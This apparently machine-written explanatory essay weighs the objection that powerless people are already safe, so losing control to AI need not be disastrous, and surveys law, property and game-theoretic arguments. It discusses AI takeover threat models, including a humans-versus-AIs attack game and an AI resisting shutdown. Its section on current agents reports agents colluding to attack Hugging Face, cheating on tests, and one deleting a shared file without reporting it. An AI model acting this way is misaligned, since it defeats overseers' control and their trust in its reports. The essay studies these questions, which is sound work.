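# The objection that most people already lack control of the world yet remain safe

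## What the objection says and which argument it answers

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. One of the most common arguments for taking that possibility seriously is that AI systems will come to make most of the important decisions, so humans will lose control of the future, and a future outside human control will probably be bad.

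One objection to this argument is that hardly anyone alive today controls the future, yet many people are safe. Neither a schoolteacher in Lyon nor the government of Luxembourg can steer the course of history or hold off a great power bent on their destruction, but both are fairly safe. If so many people live safely without control, then lack of control is not enough to show that humans are in danger.

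### The loss-of-control argument

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the argument in 2024 in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. They call it "loss of control via inferiority", and it has four premises:

1. AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably leave most decisions to AI systems.
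3. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans will have lost control of the future.
4. A future over which humans have no control will probably be bad for them.

The page illustrates the idea with the coronation of Henry VI. A child monarch has all the official power but still struggles to act in his own interest, because his advisers are so much more competent than he is. A longer page, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, adds the premise that AI systems will often be able to take over decisions that nobody gave them, since a better decision-maker can manipulate the situation. It also quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old heir to a trillion-dollar company. He must hire an adult to run it and has no adult ally to help him tell the honest applicants from those who merely interview well.

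The first three premises are about who makes decisions. Only the last is about how people fare, and it gets the least support. Both pages list counterarguments to the earlier premises, such as that people already own software far superior to themselves and do not seem to lose power by it. Neither page gives a separate reason for thinking that a future outside human control would be bad. Cotra's story comes closest, but the threat to the boy comes from the manager's dishonesty. With an honest manager, he would have just as little control and still be perfectly well off.

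The wording of that premise also shifts between the two pages. In the list, the future will "probably" be bad "for humans". On the longer page, "probably" is gone and the future will be bad "according to human values". These are different standards. If AI systems left the Earth alone and used the rest of the galaxy for something pointless, the outcome might be fine for the people living through it but a terrible waste by human values. The safety of schoolteachers is much more relevant to the first standard than to the second.

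Other versions of the case for AI risk contain the same step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. One premise is that the problem will grow until humanity has no power left, and another is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad mentions several ways to deny the second premise, for example that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous. People who reply in these ways accept a future without humans but dispute that it would be so bad. The objection about powerless people is to an earlier assumption, that people without power must come to great harm.

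A closely related argument is the second species argument. Humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better. AI would in effect be a species that does both better than humans, so it would dominate humans. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, by AI Impacts, quotes Carlsmith's short version: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." One of the counterarguments AI Impacts lists is a version of the objection about countries. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones, but they do not wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually gained independence. Grace and her co-authors list this as a reply to the second species argument, though it applies to the loss-of-control argument at least as well.

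### Control, power and catastrophe

*Control of the future* is the ability to decide, or reliably influence, how the world goes in the long run. People also use the word "control" for smaller things, such as a driver's choice of where a bus goes or a passenger's choice of seat. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it always depends on who has it and at what level. By that definition, most adults control a fair amount of their own lives, such as what they eat and where they live, but almost nothing at the level of civilisation.

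In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that even humanity as a whole has ever controlled its future. Nobody decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex or that slavery would become common. He also compares hunter-gatherers with the people in the film *The Matrix*, whom machines keep inside a simulated world. The people in the film have far less control over their own lives than hunter-gatherers had, but they may not have much less control over the long-run future.

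A person is *powerless* if she could not stop a stronger party that chose to harm her. A pedestrian on a crossing, for example, is powerless against the driver of the lorry that has stopped for her. Being powerless is different from lacking control of the future. An isolated country with nuclear weapons may have little influence over the world's future but still be able to deter any attacker. Ordinary individuals are powerless and also lack control of the future, so the objection can appeal to either fact.

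An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes his 2013 wording. Humanity could survive the second kind of catastrophe, as a violinist can survive a hand injury that permanently ends her career.

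*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how humans might slowly lose influence without an AI coup, distinguishes two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. For example, a family that owned half the land in a village may be richer once the village has become a city, but have little say in how it is run. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them looks rich. This happens to a pensioner in a boom town when newcomers bid up rent and fuel until she can afford neither. The paper describes AI systems outcompeting humans for land, energy and raw materials in much the same way.

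They count even the milder outcome as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer use resources for ends of its own choosing. So a world full of comfortable people might still be an existential catastrophe. The objection does little to answer this, because it appeals only to safety from death and destitution.

### The objection step by step

The economist Tyler Cowen raises the objection in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that, with or without AI, an individual has "near-zero bargaining power" against a society united against him, yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He attributes this to the strong not colluding enough to extract much from the weak.

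In numbered form, the objection is this:

1. Almost every person and every small nation lacks control of the future and is powerless against the strongest parties in the world.
2. Most of these people and nations are nevertheless in little danger of extermination or ruin.
3. So a party can lack control, and be powerless as well, without being in grave danger.
4. The loss-of-control argument goes from humanity's lack of control to a bad future for humans, and it offers no further reason.
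5. So the argument as it stands does not show that losing control would be disastrous. Its defenders need another premise, about what those in control would want or do.

The word "most" in step 2 matters because states have massacred people who could not resist them. Historical evidence is needed to determine how often this happens and to whom.

Cowen's opening question belongs to a different objection. Some critics argue that humans cannot lose control of the future because they never had it, which is an objection to the word "lose". One answer, from the discussion under Garfinkel's post, is that humanity could still lose the *potential* for control. The objection in the numbered steps does not depend on who is right about this. Someone making it can accept that humans would lose something and still ask why that would lead to harm.

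Grace (2022) makes the same kind of demand in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, with corporations in place of small nations. She rewrites the standard argument for AI risk so that it concerns corporations: they pursue goals, those goals differ from human ones, and they are far more competent than any individual. Few people conclude that corporations will end the world. One might answer that corporations consist of humans, or are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace says that defenders of the AI argument then need to mention these features, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. They may well be able to supply this missing premise.

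### Three claims of different strength

People who raise the objection can mean any of three things, and they often slide between them:

- (a) Powerlessness does not entail danger.
- (b) Powerlessness is not even evidence of danger.
- (c) People would be safe under dominant AI.

The pedestrian example is enough to show that powerlessness does not entail danger, since one clear case refutes the general rule that whoever lacks power fares badly. It leaves open the narrower claim that *humanity* would *probably* fare badly. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the blog edition of the wiki list, goes no further than rejecting the general rule when it notes that differences in capability "don't necessarily lead to extinction".

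Grace, a leading compiler of arguments for AI risk, seems to accept something similar. In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026), she writes that a more unequal distribution of "cognitive labor", meaning useful thinking, seems "bad, but not fatal". She worries that most of this new thinking will go to new agents whose values do not favour a long and flourishing human future. So her own case does not rest on inequality of power alone.

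The claim that powerlessness is no evidence of danger is much harder to defend. A low rate of harm does not establish it. If, to use invented figures, a stronger party ruined one in a thousand of the powerless each year and one in ten thousand of those with some defence, nearly all the powerless would be safe, but powerlessness would still multiply the risk by ten. The definition of powerlessness also suggests that it increases risk. A party that could stop any attacker is safe from attack, so if the powerless ever suffer an attack, being powerless increases the risk of one.

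The philosopher Adam Bales gives a further reason, specific to AI, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Many decisions now lie with people who care whether humanity continues to exist, and he points out that handing civilisation to AI systems without that concern would remove a safeguard against extinction. So the strict claim looks false. A weaker version is still defensible, which is that powerlessness may be some evidence of danger but too little to justify "probably bad" without other premises. This is probably the most useful version of the objection.

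The claim that people would be safe under dominant AI is a bold forecast. Cowen makes a forecast of this kind on Marginal Revolution when he calls "checks and balances forever" by far the likelier outcome, and the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Matthew Barnett have argued that law and property could protect humans as they protect the weak today. The safety of schoolteachers under human governments is not enough to establish such a forecast. That would also take evidence about how AI systems would behave, including *misaligned* ones, whose goals differ from what the people they affect want, and *superintelligent* ones, which are far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. The claim that powerlessness does not entail danger does not depend on the forecast, so a critic who shows that dominant AI would be dangerous refutes only the forecast.

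### One person and all of humanity

The objection compares a single person, or a small nation, with humanity as a whole. A schoolteacher in Lyon has little power, but the judges, officers and voters around her are also human, and together they have a good deal. If humanity lost control, no humans would have such power. The objection therefore depends on whether the safety of a person or small nation with little power is evidence that humanity would be safe without control.

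The comparison has some merit because, from any one person's point of view, other people's values already decide the long-run future. Grace argues that if an AI system's values fell within the range of human values, a future shaped by them should be no worse in expectation than one shaped by other humans. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether AI values would fall within that range.

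The objection is about safety, and someone can accept all of it and still think it bad to lack control. Bales separates three things that "disempowerment" might mean. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties. *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power. Bales draws here on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that the ability to exercise such power is enough for domination, even if the stronger party never uses it. The objection is that disenfranchisement need not bring incapacitation or death. It does not address domination. Someone can agree that the servant of a kind master is well fed and safe, and still find his position intolerable.

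Defenders of the loss-of-control argument have two main replies, and each supplies the kind of premise that step 5 requires. The *shared-interest reply* is that the weak are safe today because the powerful are human and want much the same world as they do, which misaligned AI would not. The *labour reply*, which is central to Kulveit and colleagues' case, is that the weak are safe because the powerful need their work, taxes and military service, and that this need would fade once AI could do the work instead.

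## The case that law and property protect the weak

Both replies attribute the safety of the weak to what the powerful want from the world or from the weak, whereas Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett attribute it to law. A schoolteacher in Lyon needs officers and courts that will act against anyone who robs or attacks her, but she doesn't need the chief of police to share her tastes or depend on her lessons. If the law is what keeps her safe, humans might be just as safe among far more capable AI systems, provided those systems keep a law that also covers humans.

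### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson makes the case by asking how someone would choose a new country if she had to leave her own for good. She would want to know whether she could prosper there, what things cost and how common robbery was. She would hardly look for a nation of short, sickly and stupid people so that she could rank above them, or choose by how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. If she were retiring, she would care less about whether anyone wanted her skills, but just as much about robbery.

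Hanson thinks people should judge future AI systems in the same way. As long as AI systems are not vastly more capable than humans, they will be humans' trading partners, and humans should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once AI systems are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees, with few skills to sell, and they will then depend on AI systems respecting property. Hanson expects the economy of that time to be so rich that even a modest claim on it would buy humans a comfortable place, though not a central one, provided that AI systems keep the peace among themselves by the same law they use with humans.

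In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson uses this argument against the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had written that if a powerful AI system valued something like scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run. Hanson replies that Chalmers gives no reason to fear AI beyond the usual reasons for fearing foreigners. People have an inherited fear of strangers, which made sense when peace depended on everyone knowing everyone else. They also fear that richer foreigners will outbid them for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view, and they fear war and theft. Hanson takes war and theft seriously, but he thinks people have reduced both over the last few centuries by getting better at making and monitoring commitments, and that empathy and similarity contributed little.

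He says that worrying about AI's values distracts people from building institutions, though he does not say that AI is harmless or that its values make no difference. He advises that humans and AI systems live mixed together, so that many alliances include both, and that they share institutions, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible.

Another advantage of rules over values is that outsiders can check whether rules are followed. An inspector can measure what comes out of a chemical company's pipe, but she can hardly tell whether the company cares about fish. Values get harder to judge as a party gets cleverer, because a clever party can do surprising things for good or bad reasons and an observer may be unable to tell which. Most people will also have no part in building any given AI system, so they would have to take its maker's word for its values.

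### Living among people who could overpower you

Barnett makes the comparison with ordinary life in a reply to Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment. Any one person is extremely weak compared with the rest of humanity, which could easily kill her or take all she owns. She does not live in fear of this because society as a whole upholds a legal order that includes her. Barnett argues that AI systems could uphold such an order even if they were collectively much more powerful than humans.

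Barnett argues that humans would still have property to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Retirees today live well enough without working, on savings, investments and state pensions, and humans could live the same way on land, businesses and shares. For those who own too little, he expects some mixture of welfare payments, charity, family support and jobs for which customers prefer a human, such as childcare. He agrees that it would be terrible if large numbers of people became destitute, but he thinks this unlikely because AI would create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy.

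He compares humanity to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class, but many did well as individuals, and some became industrialists. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, he predicts relative but not absolute disempowerment.

Grace's comparison with corporations can support the same case. Corporations are far more capable than any individual, but people and other organisations mostly keep the problems corporations cause within bounds, partly through incentives. Grace observes that even particularly evil people seldom do anything too objectionable, because it is usually not in their interest. So an AI system might be safe without having human values, as long as its values fall within the wider range that incentives can keep in check. She adds that this range is probably smaller for more capable creatures, which seems right, since cleverer ones have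 more ways to avoid penalties.

### How much property would buy

If AI systems fully respected property rights, humans would keep what they own, but they would be safe only if it could still buy what they need. One worry about Barnett's view is that AI systems would manage capital better than humans and eventually own nearly all of it.

In a simple example, AI systems start with 1% of the world's wealth and earn 10% a year on it, while humans start with 99% and earn 5%. Both reinvest everything. Each year, AI wealth grows relative to human wealth by a factor of 1.10/1.05. The two are equal when (1.10/1.05)^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 99 years.

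| Year | Human share of all wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 times |
| 50 | 91% | 11 times |
| 99 | 50% | 125 times |
| 150 | 8% | 1,500 times |
| 200 | 0.9% | 17,000 times |

Humans lose almost their whole share of the world's wealth but become 125 times richer. For goods that the economy can make more of, such as clothes, medicines and films, only the increase in their wealth matters. They can buy more of these than they could ever use, however much the AI systems own.

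Land is different, because nobody can make much more of it. If humans and AI systems put the same fraction of their wealth into land, each side's share of the land will match its share of the wealth. If humans need a third of the world's land to feed themselves, they would have too little after about 114 years, when their share of all wealth would drop below a third, even though they would be more than 250 times richer than at the start. They could keep enough land for longer by spending a larger part of their wealth on it, as poor households spend a larger part of their income on food. They could also grow more food on less land.

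AI systems may or may not leave humans short of energy. If they build so much generating capacity that power becomes cheap, humans will have plenty. If most energy still comes from sunlight falling on the Earth, then every field of solar panels will take up land that could have grown wheat. Competition can be less of a problem if AI systems want different things from humans, just as Hanson points out that competition for sea views is less of a problem if rich newcomers prefer mountains. But different goals don't prevent competition for energy, because it is useful for nearly any purpose. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy them both, but they will still compete for energy if each project might fail without enough of it.

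Property law does offer some protection. A farmer who already owns her land does not have to outbid anyone for it, and she can legally refuse any offer to buy it. The danger is to people who rent, or who buy their food from farmers who have since sold their land. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about absolute disempowerment mostly concerns these people.

Hanson uses horses as his example of being outbid. When cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn enough to pay for their upkeep. But horses owned nothing, and he thinks modest savings and secure property rights would be enough for many human descendants to survive.

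The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The gap in returns might not exist, because humans could buy shares in companies that AI systems run, as pensioners now hold shares in companies they could never manage. If humans and AI systems earned the same returns, humans would keep their 99% indefinitely. But human owners would then need honest managers whose work they cannot follow, as the eight-year-old heir does in Ajeya Cotra's story.

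Other assumptions are too favourable to humans. The example assumes that everyone reinvests their returns, but retirees spend theirs. If humans spent three percentage points of their 5% annual return, AI systems would catch up after about 61 years, when humans would be only 3.3 times richer. The 99% is also humanity's combined share. Someone who owns nothing and can no longer sell her labour would earn no returns, so she would depend entirely on the welfare and charity that Barnett expects.

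### Who would enforce the law

The harder question is whether AI systems would respect property at all. The schoolteacher's safety depends on people stronger than she is. If someone burgles her flat, she calls the police, and if a police officer robs her, other officers and a judge can deal with him. No one has the power to make all the officers and judges do this. They enforce the law largely because each expects the others to enforce it and to punish anyone who does not. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, similarly describe law as coordinating "millions of independent actors" around shared expectations.

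If AI systems did the policing, judging and soldiering, human safety would depend on what AI systems expected of one another. Humans might still write the laws, but they would be protected only if AI systems enforced those laws. This might work if there were many independent AI systems, each with reason to fear the rest, but it would not work if they all acted as one, because no AI police officer would then arrest another. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies of one system are in effect a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate.

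The comparison with corporations has the same weakness. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, accepts that people already have some control over states and corporations, which have superhuman abilities. But he argues that people have achieved this only by getting a similarly powerful body to penalise the dangerous one, as when states impose sanctions or the EU legislates against social media companies. If he is right, the example of corporations is reassuring only if something as powerful as the AI systems remains on the side of humans.

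Bowkis suggests that other AI systems could play that part. In one scheme, two of them argue before a human judge, and each has an interest in exposing the other's lies. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. He admits that people may not be able to judge a debate between sufficiently powerful systems.

One sceptic asked Barnett whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat. They could not, but a defender of law can reply that this was because chimpanzees cannot make or understand promises. In Hanson's account, the parties to a legal order need to know what behaviour to expect from one another and speak languages that someone can translate, but they can differ in other ways. Humans would easily meet this standard, and they would have written the law to begin with.

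Chimpanzees cannot read or sign documents, which explains why nobody made a treaty with them, but it does not explain why the stronger party would keep one. If they could, they might have held the deeds to their forest, but they would still have needed someone willing to enforce those deeds against loggers. Hanson himself remarks that people pay lip service to wild animals without liking them much, because animals do not obey laws and are hard to form productive relationships with. Retired humans would obey laws, but they might be nearly as hard to trade with.

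### One law for AI systems and humans

Hanson's condition about using the same law is meant to supply the missing motive. AI systems will presumably own things that rivals would like to take. If they let another AI system seize a human's savings, they weaken the rule that protects their own property. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a social contract between humans and AI systems, makes a similar argument. AI systems that joined the contract would gain protection from each other as well as from humans, so they would have a reason to stay in it even if they cared nothing for humans.

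How much this protects humans depends on how easily AI systems could separate their own rights from those of humans. An AI system that sees a court strip a human of her property might conclude that courts have become unreliable for everyone, or only for humans. People easily make distinctions of this kind. They consider it theft to take a neighbour's cow, but ordinary farming to take a calf from its mother. Governments have honoured contracts among their own citizens while breaking treaties with weaker peoples.

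Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. It confiscated everything they owned and used the proceeds to hunt for others. This also harmed creditors, who could not recover their loans once a merchant was in prison, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese in general.

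In Hanson's argument, a loss like this should deter the strong from excluding anyone, but it did not deter the Inquisition. Emmer writes that the king and the nobility could do little to stop it, even though Portugal was driving out its own commercial class. The Inquisition took the money, and the rest of the country bore most of the loss. A general interest in secure property may therefore do little to protect a weak group if some powerful body gains by robbing it and others bear the loss.

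Hanson's advice to mix humans and AI systems together would help with this problem. If most firms had both human and AI owners, nobody could rob the human owners without damaging the AI owners' business. But AI systems could still easily tell who was human, whereas the Inquisition had to hunt for secret Jews.

### Whether AI agents keep rules now

Current AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, provide some evidence about whether such systems follow rules. The evidence is indirect because none of these agents has legal rights and property to lose.

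In the most dramatic case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined the attack, and agents did so despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

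The agents also made rules for one another. They developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to coordinate their work, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. They kept a kind of order among themselves while breaking the rules humans had set for them, which is the pattern that Hanson's single law is supposed to prevent. But they shared an aim, so this is not much evidence about how AI systems with competing aims would treat each other or humans.

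Models differ widely in how often they break rules. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent tasked with freeing up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The incident was trivial, but it violated something like property.

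Judging by the lowest figures, developers can train models to keep rules fairly reliably, at least in tests. But newer models are not always better. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. Knowing the rules is not enough either. In earlier tests by the institute, all five models cheated, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that, when asked afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

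A legal order can survive a lot of rule-breaking. People break laws constantly, but the schoolteacher is still safe because others respond to violations. So how AI agents react to each other's violations may matter more than how often any one of them cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In large networks of agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

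Rejection is much milder than a fine or a prison sentence, so Vaid's results don't show whether real penalties would work. But they count against the idea that shared expectations alone would keep AI systems honest. If each agent follows the rules because the others do, one visible violation can lead to many more.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

AI systems now own nothing, and their owners may delete them at will. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think this makes a violent conflict more likely. They argue that humans would be safer if AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue those who damage them, as corporations can. Their argument requires only that AI systems respond to incentives, not that they are conscious or can suffer.

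If a company's AI system has somewhat different goals from the company, the company has good reason to retrain it or switch it off. A system that foresees this has good reason to resist, and since governments would back the company, it has reason to disable humans in general. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", who can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. The payoffs are invented, and the argument depends on how they compare.

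| | Without contracts | With contracts and repeated trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Without contracts, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

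A treaty not to attack would not solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, the other would have no court left in which to sue. Threatening AI systems with punishment would add little, because they already expect humans to switch them off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be switched off would work. Humans could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems grew stronger, because a side that expects to lose its lead has a reason to strike early.

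Proponents hope that small, ordinary trades will keep the peace. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, for example, and a court could enforce a contract of that size. In the model, each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3. An attack gives the attacker 5,000 but ends all trade, so after 1,667 trades a side that stays peaceful has gained more than an attacker would.

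Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they concern people who could expect to have something to offer each other for generations.

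The model supports a weaker conclusion than the article draws from it. Salib and Goldstein write that contract rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. But cooperation isn't dominant on their own figures, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. With trade, peace is stable once both sides expect it, but so is war. Law might then help by giving everyone an obvious peaceful arrangement to expect, a role they also give it.

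Another difficulty is that the model ignores discounting, the practice of valuing future gains less than present ones. A footnote suggests that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth only a fraction d of the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth no more than 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. For an AI system that discounts the future at 5% a year, trading with humans every day is worth about 22,000 in total, so it should keep the peace, but trading once a week is worth about 3,200, so it should attack. The payoffs are arbitrary, so these thresholds are too, but an impatient system might prefer to attack however long the trade could go on.

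Past trades do not protect anyone either. An AI system that has made 1,667 profitable trades will still compare what it could gain from future trades with what it could seize now. If trade has made humans rich, there will be more to seize. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace in their model requires trade to continue with no known end, and that AI systems would do better to take humans' resources immediately if humans had nothing to offer. Humans could sell land and computers only until the AI systems had bought all they wanted. After that, safety would depend on human labour still being worth something to AI systems, which Salib and Goldstein think could remain true for longer than most people expect.

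Giving AI systems property rights could also help them gain power. Grace notes that AI systems without the legal rights of humans might be at a disadvantage in trade and politics, which would make it harder for them to gain power. Property rights would remove much of that disadvantage and let AI systems start building wealth of their own, as in the 1% example.

Some experts also worry that rights for AI would outlaw an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that legal systems already resolve frequent conflicts between human rights, so they could also balance an AI system's rights against human safety. *Against Coercion* goes much further and proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of the computing resources they need to exist and of their weights, the learned numbers that determine how they behave. Those terms seem hard to reconcile with humans keeping an off-switch.

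The most serious limit is that Salib and Goldstein restrict their model to AI systems of moderate power, for which a war with humans would be risky. They set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity, because such systems might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. In their game, humans can still attack and win. The schoolteacher cannot do that against the French state, and humans who had lost control of the future could not do it against AI systems. So the proposal might help keep the peace while humans are still strong enough to fight, but it gives little reason to expect safety once they are powerless.

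## The case that self-interest restrains the strong

People who can't defend themselves and have no one to defend them might still be safe if their ruler gains more by keeping them alive and working. A farmer keeps his best dairy cow alive because he profits from her milk, even if no law requires it. Economists have used this idea to explain why people under tyrants have mostly survived, and one of them has applied it to superintelligent AI. If he is right, humans could lose control of the future to a system that doesn't care about them and still avoid catastrophe.

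### Why bandits settle down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) begins with a puzzle from 1920s China, when warlords ruled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money, yet most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the wandering bandits he fought, who robbed a place and left.

Olson argues that a thief who stays in one place has a reason to take less. A *roving bandit* takes everything he can carry, since he gains nothing from what he leaves behind. His victims then have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A *stationary bandit* robs the same people every year. If he takes only part of the harvest and keeps other thieves out, people will plant more, and he will collect more in the long run. He will also forbid murder, because it reduces the number of people he can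 tax.

Olson calls the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an *encompassing interest*. A ruler who collects a third of all income gains a dollar whenever the country becomes three dollars richer. So he will keep spending on order and public works until the last dollar he spends adds only three dollars to national income. He will also raise taxes until a further rise would shrink the economy enough to reduce what he collects. Olson compares him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf. The comparison also shows the limits of this protection, because a rancher who keeps his cattle healthy still decides when to slaughter them.

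The theory applies only if the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who looks only a year ahead gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's taxes on it, and in the extreme case he becomes a roving bandit again. Olson thinks rulers have often been this short-sighted. He finds no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property. Absolute rulers' promises are also never fully credible, because no judge has authority over them.

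The argument also requires the ruler to care about revenue. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), objects that much of the argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and names Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both ruled for decades and presided over famines that killed millions of the people whose grain they were taking. Olson thought Stalin fitted the theory, since his regime obtained a larger share of output for its own purposes than any before it. Cowen and Olson could both be right, because a ruler can extract a great deal from a country while starving part of it. A misaligned AI with a single acquisitive goal might fit the theory better than Stalin did, as it would have no ideology to interfere with that goal.

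### Thompson's four games

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks what a superintelligent AI would do if it gave no weight to human welfare. He borrows Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson analyses four games between the AI and humans, in which humans lose one form of protection after another. He writes the payoffs as letters rather than numbers, and his results depend mainly on how they rank.

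Humans can still punish the AI. If it buys the zinc, it earns E. If it steals the zinc and nobody reacts, it earns S, which is more than E because it pays nothing. If humans respond, they take the zinc back and perhaps cut the AI's electricity or computing power, which leaves it with a loss of P. So S > E > −P, and an AI that expects punishment will trade. It should expect punishment only if punishing costs humans less than the theft does. If punishing costs 20, they will punish a theft that costs them 50 but overlook one that costs them 10. Even a well-policed AI would therefore get away with small thefts, much as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement is too expensive.

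Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that it has equally strong rivals, each in control of its own area. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. The local AI can now also *skim*, taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people stay. Skimming earns it T every year. If it steals everything, it earns S once, but people leave for good and it earns only a smaller amount, s, in each later year. It never buys zinc, because skimming always earns it more than buying would. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AI systems compete for people by taking less from them.

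Competition of this kind helps people only if they have something to offer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes AI systems that bid for human cooperation. The losing systems must work without humans, and each produces a fraction θ of what the winner does. Competition can push the human share of output up to 1 − θ, the full value of human help. People could therefore get up to 10% if an AI system could produce 90% as much without them, but only up to 0.1% if it could produce 99.9% as much. Copies of the same model may not compete for human help at all.

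Thompson also covers that situation, in which humans are trapped under a single AI, or under several that collude, and have no moves left in the game. The AI can trade, steal everything or tax. The ranking is still S > T > s > E, but T now stands for the yearly tax. As with Olson's stationary bandit, stealing everything still ruins later income, this time because people who have lost everything have little reason to make more zinc.

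Whether the AI taxes or steals depends on its *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of next year's income. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose that S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10. If the AI steals, it gains an extra 60 this year but loses 30 in every later year. It will therefore tax if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. This condition is easy to meet, because the AI only has to value next year's income at two thirds or more of this year's.

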